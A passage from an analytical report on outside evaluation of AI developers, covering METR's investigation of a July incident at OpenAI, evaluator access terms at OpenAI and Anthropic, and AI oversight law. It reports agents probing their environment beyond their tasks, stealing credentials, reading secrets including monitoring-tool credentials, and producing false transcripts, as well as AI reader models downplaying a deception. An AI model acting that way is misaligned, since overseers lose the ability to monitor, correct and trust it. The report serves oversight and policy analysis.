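The lack of access to training data matters because that data could help show whether the behaviour will return. OpenAI examined this itself and reports that agents were sometimes rewarded in training for probing their surroundings in ways their tasks did not allow, and that such probing became more common during one training run. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent something so unflattering. But METR's investigation did not cover the cause or the planned remedies.

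For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Outsiders would need the developer to cooperate and to preserve the model. After the incident, OpenAI restricted even its own researchers' access to the main model, which made another accident less likely but prevented METR from checking how the model behaved in similar situations. A developer could keep a sealed copy for investigators to run under supervision.

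METR acknowledges that a narrower investigation can provide basic facts sooner. The invoice company could find out within a day which payments had gone to the wrong account, and warn the suppliers, before spending weeks investigating why the agents had sent the payments there.

### Protecting the observers

The false transcripts and the theft of credentials are relevant to another proposal. METR's *Updates* (2026) summarises the organisation's argument of 6 October that people should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. These tools record what a system does so that people can examine it. At the invoice company, they include the gateway's log and the recorder on the agents' machine. Engineers who use such tools mainly to find ordinary faults may not have designed them to withstand an attack by the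 system they record.

The events of 19 July support METR's argument. OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents at 12:03. According to the technical report, at 14:43 the agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The agents therefore had credentials for the tool for almost three hours, though OpenAI describes no interference with it.

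OpenAI similarly advises companies to assume that models may attack the control environment itself, and to use several independent controls so that defeating one is not enough. METR's list of posts describes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities.

The invoice company should first keep the recorder's passwords out of any store that the agents' machines can reach. It should also set up an alarm that alerts someone when the recorder stops writing entries. The recorder normally writes 10,000 entries in an eight-hour day, about one every three seconds, so five minutes without an entry would be suspicious. The alarm should run on a separate system, because an agent that can stop the recorder might otherwise stop the alarm too. However, a steady stream of false entries would not trigger the alarm.

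Stronger protection can slow ordinary repairs because engineers need the same records to find out why a payment failed. The company can reduce the delay by letting many engineers read the logs while requiring two people to approve any change to the recorder.

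## Outside evaluators and legal duties

METR could investigate the July incident only because OpenAI agreed to give it access, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Premise 6 is that the overseer does not share the interests it is meant to check. METR had little to gain from a flattering report, but OpenAI had some control over what METR saw and published.

An evaluator's independence of interest depends on who chooses and pays it, what it may see, what it may publish, and whether it can make anything stop. Suppose the invoice company hires an outside accountant to examine how its agents pay suppliers. The finance director chooses the accountant, sets the fee, selects the files, reads the draft first and decides what to do about it. Even a scrupulous accountant may then produce a report that suits the director, because an accountant who is given only files without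 problems will honestly report no problems. An accountant who sees everything still can't warn the suppliers without permission to publish, and even with that permission may have no way to stop the next faulty payment.

### Six people inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. A team from METR had started to receive this access by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

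METR's team has six members. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may tell the team whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the same three categories as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications, so the restrictions may apply to what METR sees, what it publishes, or both.

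Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. If Anthropic stretched a category to cover an embarrassing finding, METR could at least tell readers that it considered the redaction unjustified.

Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It does accept access and tokens from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs permission to study Anthropic's models. Because METR exists to study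 the most capable models, it has a lot to lose if a company withdraws access.

METR's only power in this arrangement is to publish. If it thought a training run was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic and then the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop the run.

METR is also the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Those in the top tier also get access close to an employee's. Published reviews from the lowest tier could mislead readers, because Anthropic can withhold unfavourable ones. If two of ten reviews were damning and Anthropic withheld them, readers would see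 only the eight favourable ones.

### Terms of publication

The pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had much stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary was complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

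The public benefits from knowing what control a company had over an outside review and whether the company used it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. After Anthropic's comments, the three METR researchers changed some wording and improved a method, but kept all their conclusions. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

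On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

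That last rule guards against publishing rumours as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what evaluators can conclude from its employees' testimony. If a clerk told the invoice company's accountant that managers often approve payments without reading them, the accountant could publish this only with the managers' agreement or after finding evidence of it in the log.

| Engagement | Company's power over the text | What the evaluator may disclose about redactions |
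|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Broad summary only, with redactions | Nothing independently |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto and unlimited redaction, neither used | That there were none |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | That they exist, and whether findings depend on them |
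| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redaction in predefined categories, no veto | Whether they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence | How they affect the conclusions |

The other three agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of such an evaluator.

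OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access. Thezvi argues that the November terms fall well short of that pledge, because the engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Three safety researchers objected that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

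### A conclusion without most of its evidence

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's research to assess how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. The study is a useful test of deep access because outsiders can't answer that question from public data. METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and could talk to researchers about what the figures meant. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to run the unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

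Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

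The access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Both versions can be accurate, but the public one did not show how close the estimate was to two.

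METR's understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its assessment. METR found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but is not confident that it has the full picture. An evaluator with less access might have settled on one of the earlier views and been more confident in it.

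The public can't follow most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

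Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, adding to the danger that worries METR. This argument is serious because a safety report that helps competitors build more capable models sooner could do more harm than good. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic chose what to redact shortly before a planned public share sale. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without anyone publishing the secrets.

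McCandlish also pointed out that the study is separate from the embedded team and began well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, while the embedded team's terms allow redactions only in the predefined categories. The next assessment may therefore contain more evidence, depending on how broadly Anthropic reads those categories.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

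The figure of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety commitments, has a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the document it filed for its share sale, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

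The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so an honest analyst could argue that the true figure is above or below two. A company with a reason to prefer "not yet" can give that answer without falsifying anything, so an evaluator with no stake in the outcome would be most valuable here. METR can publish its own answer, but Anthropic is responsible for applying its own policy.

An outside evaluator's answer may also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. If the invoice company's accountant took that long to report an unsafe payment rule, the agents would take about 8,000 more consequential steps under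 it.

### METR's request for transcripts

On 14 October METR published a proposal for assessing risk inside AI companies. METR asks developers for internal transcripts and the capacity to read roughly 400 million tokens a minute. If a company can redact material, METR wants the right to disclose whether it did so and whether important findings depend on what it removed. METR applied this approach to transparency in November.

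An evaluator that receives only the sessions flagged by the company's monitor can't find out what the monitor missed. METR had already encountered a misleading selection when OpenAI's first set of transcripts from July turned out to cover only about 30 per cent of the activity. With all the transcripts, an evaluator can draw its own random sample or search for patterns the company never thought of.

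At three-quarters of a word per token, METR's capacity of 400 million tokens a minute is about 300 million words a minute. A person reads perhaps 250 words a minute, so matching that would take 1.2 million people reading without a break. In a week, METR could read about four trillion tokens. Anthropic's published flag rates suggest that its software screens 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. METR could read all of them if they averaged no more than 80,000 tokens each at the low estimate, or 40,000 at the high one.

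AI models would therefore have to read the transcripts. These would quite possibly be the developer's own models, since companies are reluctant to let confidential transcripts leave their systems. METR's interests would still be separate from the developer's, but its mistakes would be much more likely to overlap with the developer's. In METR's July investigation, the models it used as readers invented differences between sets of data and played down a deception. METR would need to plant known cases among the transcripts to measure how many its readers miss, just as a company should with its own monitor.

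OpenAI acknowledges that its November agreement with METR is narrower than METR's proposed alignment assessment, which would survey misbehaviour broadly. The agreement covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

### Too few people, and people the company chose

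Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes Anthropic's decision to give independent researchers employee-level access, but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results, and wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability.

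Krell is right about single steps. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Six people reading decisions full time, at 30 seconds each, would get through about 115,000 in 20 working days, or one in 8,700. Even if they missed nothing and found no harmful decisions, around 26,000 of the billion could still be harmful.

The best reply is that evaluators can examine the checks instead of the steps. A small team can find out whether a company's monitor receives all the traffic it is supposed to, how it performs on planted attacks, and whether anyone acts on its alerts. METR did this kind of work at OpenAI and estimated that monitoring coverage was much lower than the company had reported. The invoice company's accountant could likewise learn a lot in a week by comparing the gateway's log with the bank's ledger, without reading most of the payments. Evaluators would still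 have to choose what to examine, and they could miss a serious problem in a part of the company they never reached.

The charge that companies pick their own reviewers is harder to answer. In September, before the arrangement began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors. For example, an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the company under audit would normally have to step aside.

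METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't go easy on its hosts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the overall argument and to a survey of how staff used the models, which it thought provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, so the criticism did not end the relationship. But one case can't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a product launch or a sale of shares.

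A company that chooses its own auditors can get a misleading result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each competent auditor has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a serious weakness in the invoice company's controls. If the company can try five auditors privately and publish the first clean report, it has about a 67 per cent chance of getting one (1 − 0.8⁵), provided the auditors' errors are unrelated. Giving auditors the right to publish without the company's permission prevents this, because the company can't suppress the first auditor's criticism. The company can still start with an auditor it expects to be lenient.

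Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, so its examiners are less financially independent than METR. But unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency, unlike METR, can order it to stop an unsafe practice. For premise 6, the power to dismiss the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. By that standard, the premise is only partly true of METR's position at Anthropic, because METR reaches its own conclusions and can publish them but stays only as long as Anthropic lets it.

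### Promises and laws about auditing

A law could take that choice away from the company, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump in September 2026, and it includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. The pledge is worded so loosely that it could cover a six-week project with limited publication as well as a permanent team with employee-like access.

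Illinois SB 315 calls for annual audits, so outside review would no longer be voluntary. An annual audit suits questions about an organisation, but it can't stop individual steps, such as a payment made months earlier. The invoice company has 25,000 consequential steps in a year of 250 working days. An auditor who arrives in December can check whether the gate worked and whether the log is complete, and can use a random sample of the steps to estimate an upper limit on the rate of harmful ones.

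The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. This resembles the licensing that Falco and colleagues proposed in 2021, though it wouldn't by itself give an honest auditor better access.

### Logs and human oversight in EU law

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering individual steps. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 12 doesn't require a recorder separate from the system or a tamper-evident log, so a system that wrote its own editable log could comply.

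Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep whichever of these logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been enough in the Australian case, where OpenAI's notice arrived after 84 days, but it might not be enough for an incident like the one from January that Anthropic found only in August.

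Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust automated results too much, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article gives people the means to intervene in any step but doesn't require anyone to review each one.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention conflicts of interest. A clerk whose manager earns a bonus for prompt payment could qualify if the clerk knew the work and had the authority to stop a payment.

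Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act does require human review of every consequential step in one area, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people and record the time of use, the database and the input that produced the match.

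This applies the two-person rule to AI, and the word "separately" means the second person cannot simply countersign the first one's verdict. Both people may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

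These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and markets, published examples of good practice in October 2026. The examples can show a bank what the regulator considers sensible, but a bank doesn't break a rule merely by working differently. British financial law makes named senior managers answerable for their parts of a firm, so someone may have to explain why an AI agent had no effective overseer. These managers are responsible for the firm's arrangements, but the firm still decides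 which payments a person sees.

| Rule or promise | Duty about single steps | Duty about the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm each remote biometric match | Design the system so that they can |
| EU AI Act, rest of Article 14 | None to review each step | Design the system so that people can override or stop it |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Record relevant events | Build in automatic logging |
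| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | None to review each step | Keep logs for six months; appoint competent overseers |
| Illinois SB 315 | None beyond what an auditor samples | Annual audits |
| California AB 1405 | None | Enrolment of auditors |
| White House Accord | None | Voluntary pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators |
| FCA examples | None, since they are not rules | Guidance on good practice |

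Paying supplier invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so even after 2027 the invoice company could let its agents pay every supplier without a clerk's approval. Its bank or insurer could still require that approval. An insurer that had to cover a $24,000 payment to the wrong account might well refuse to insure a company without an approval gate.
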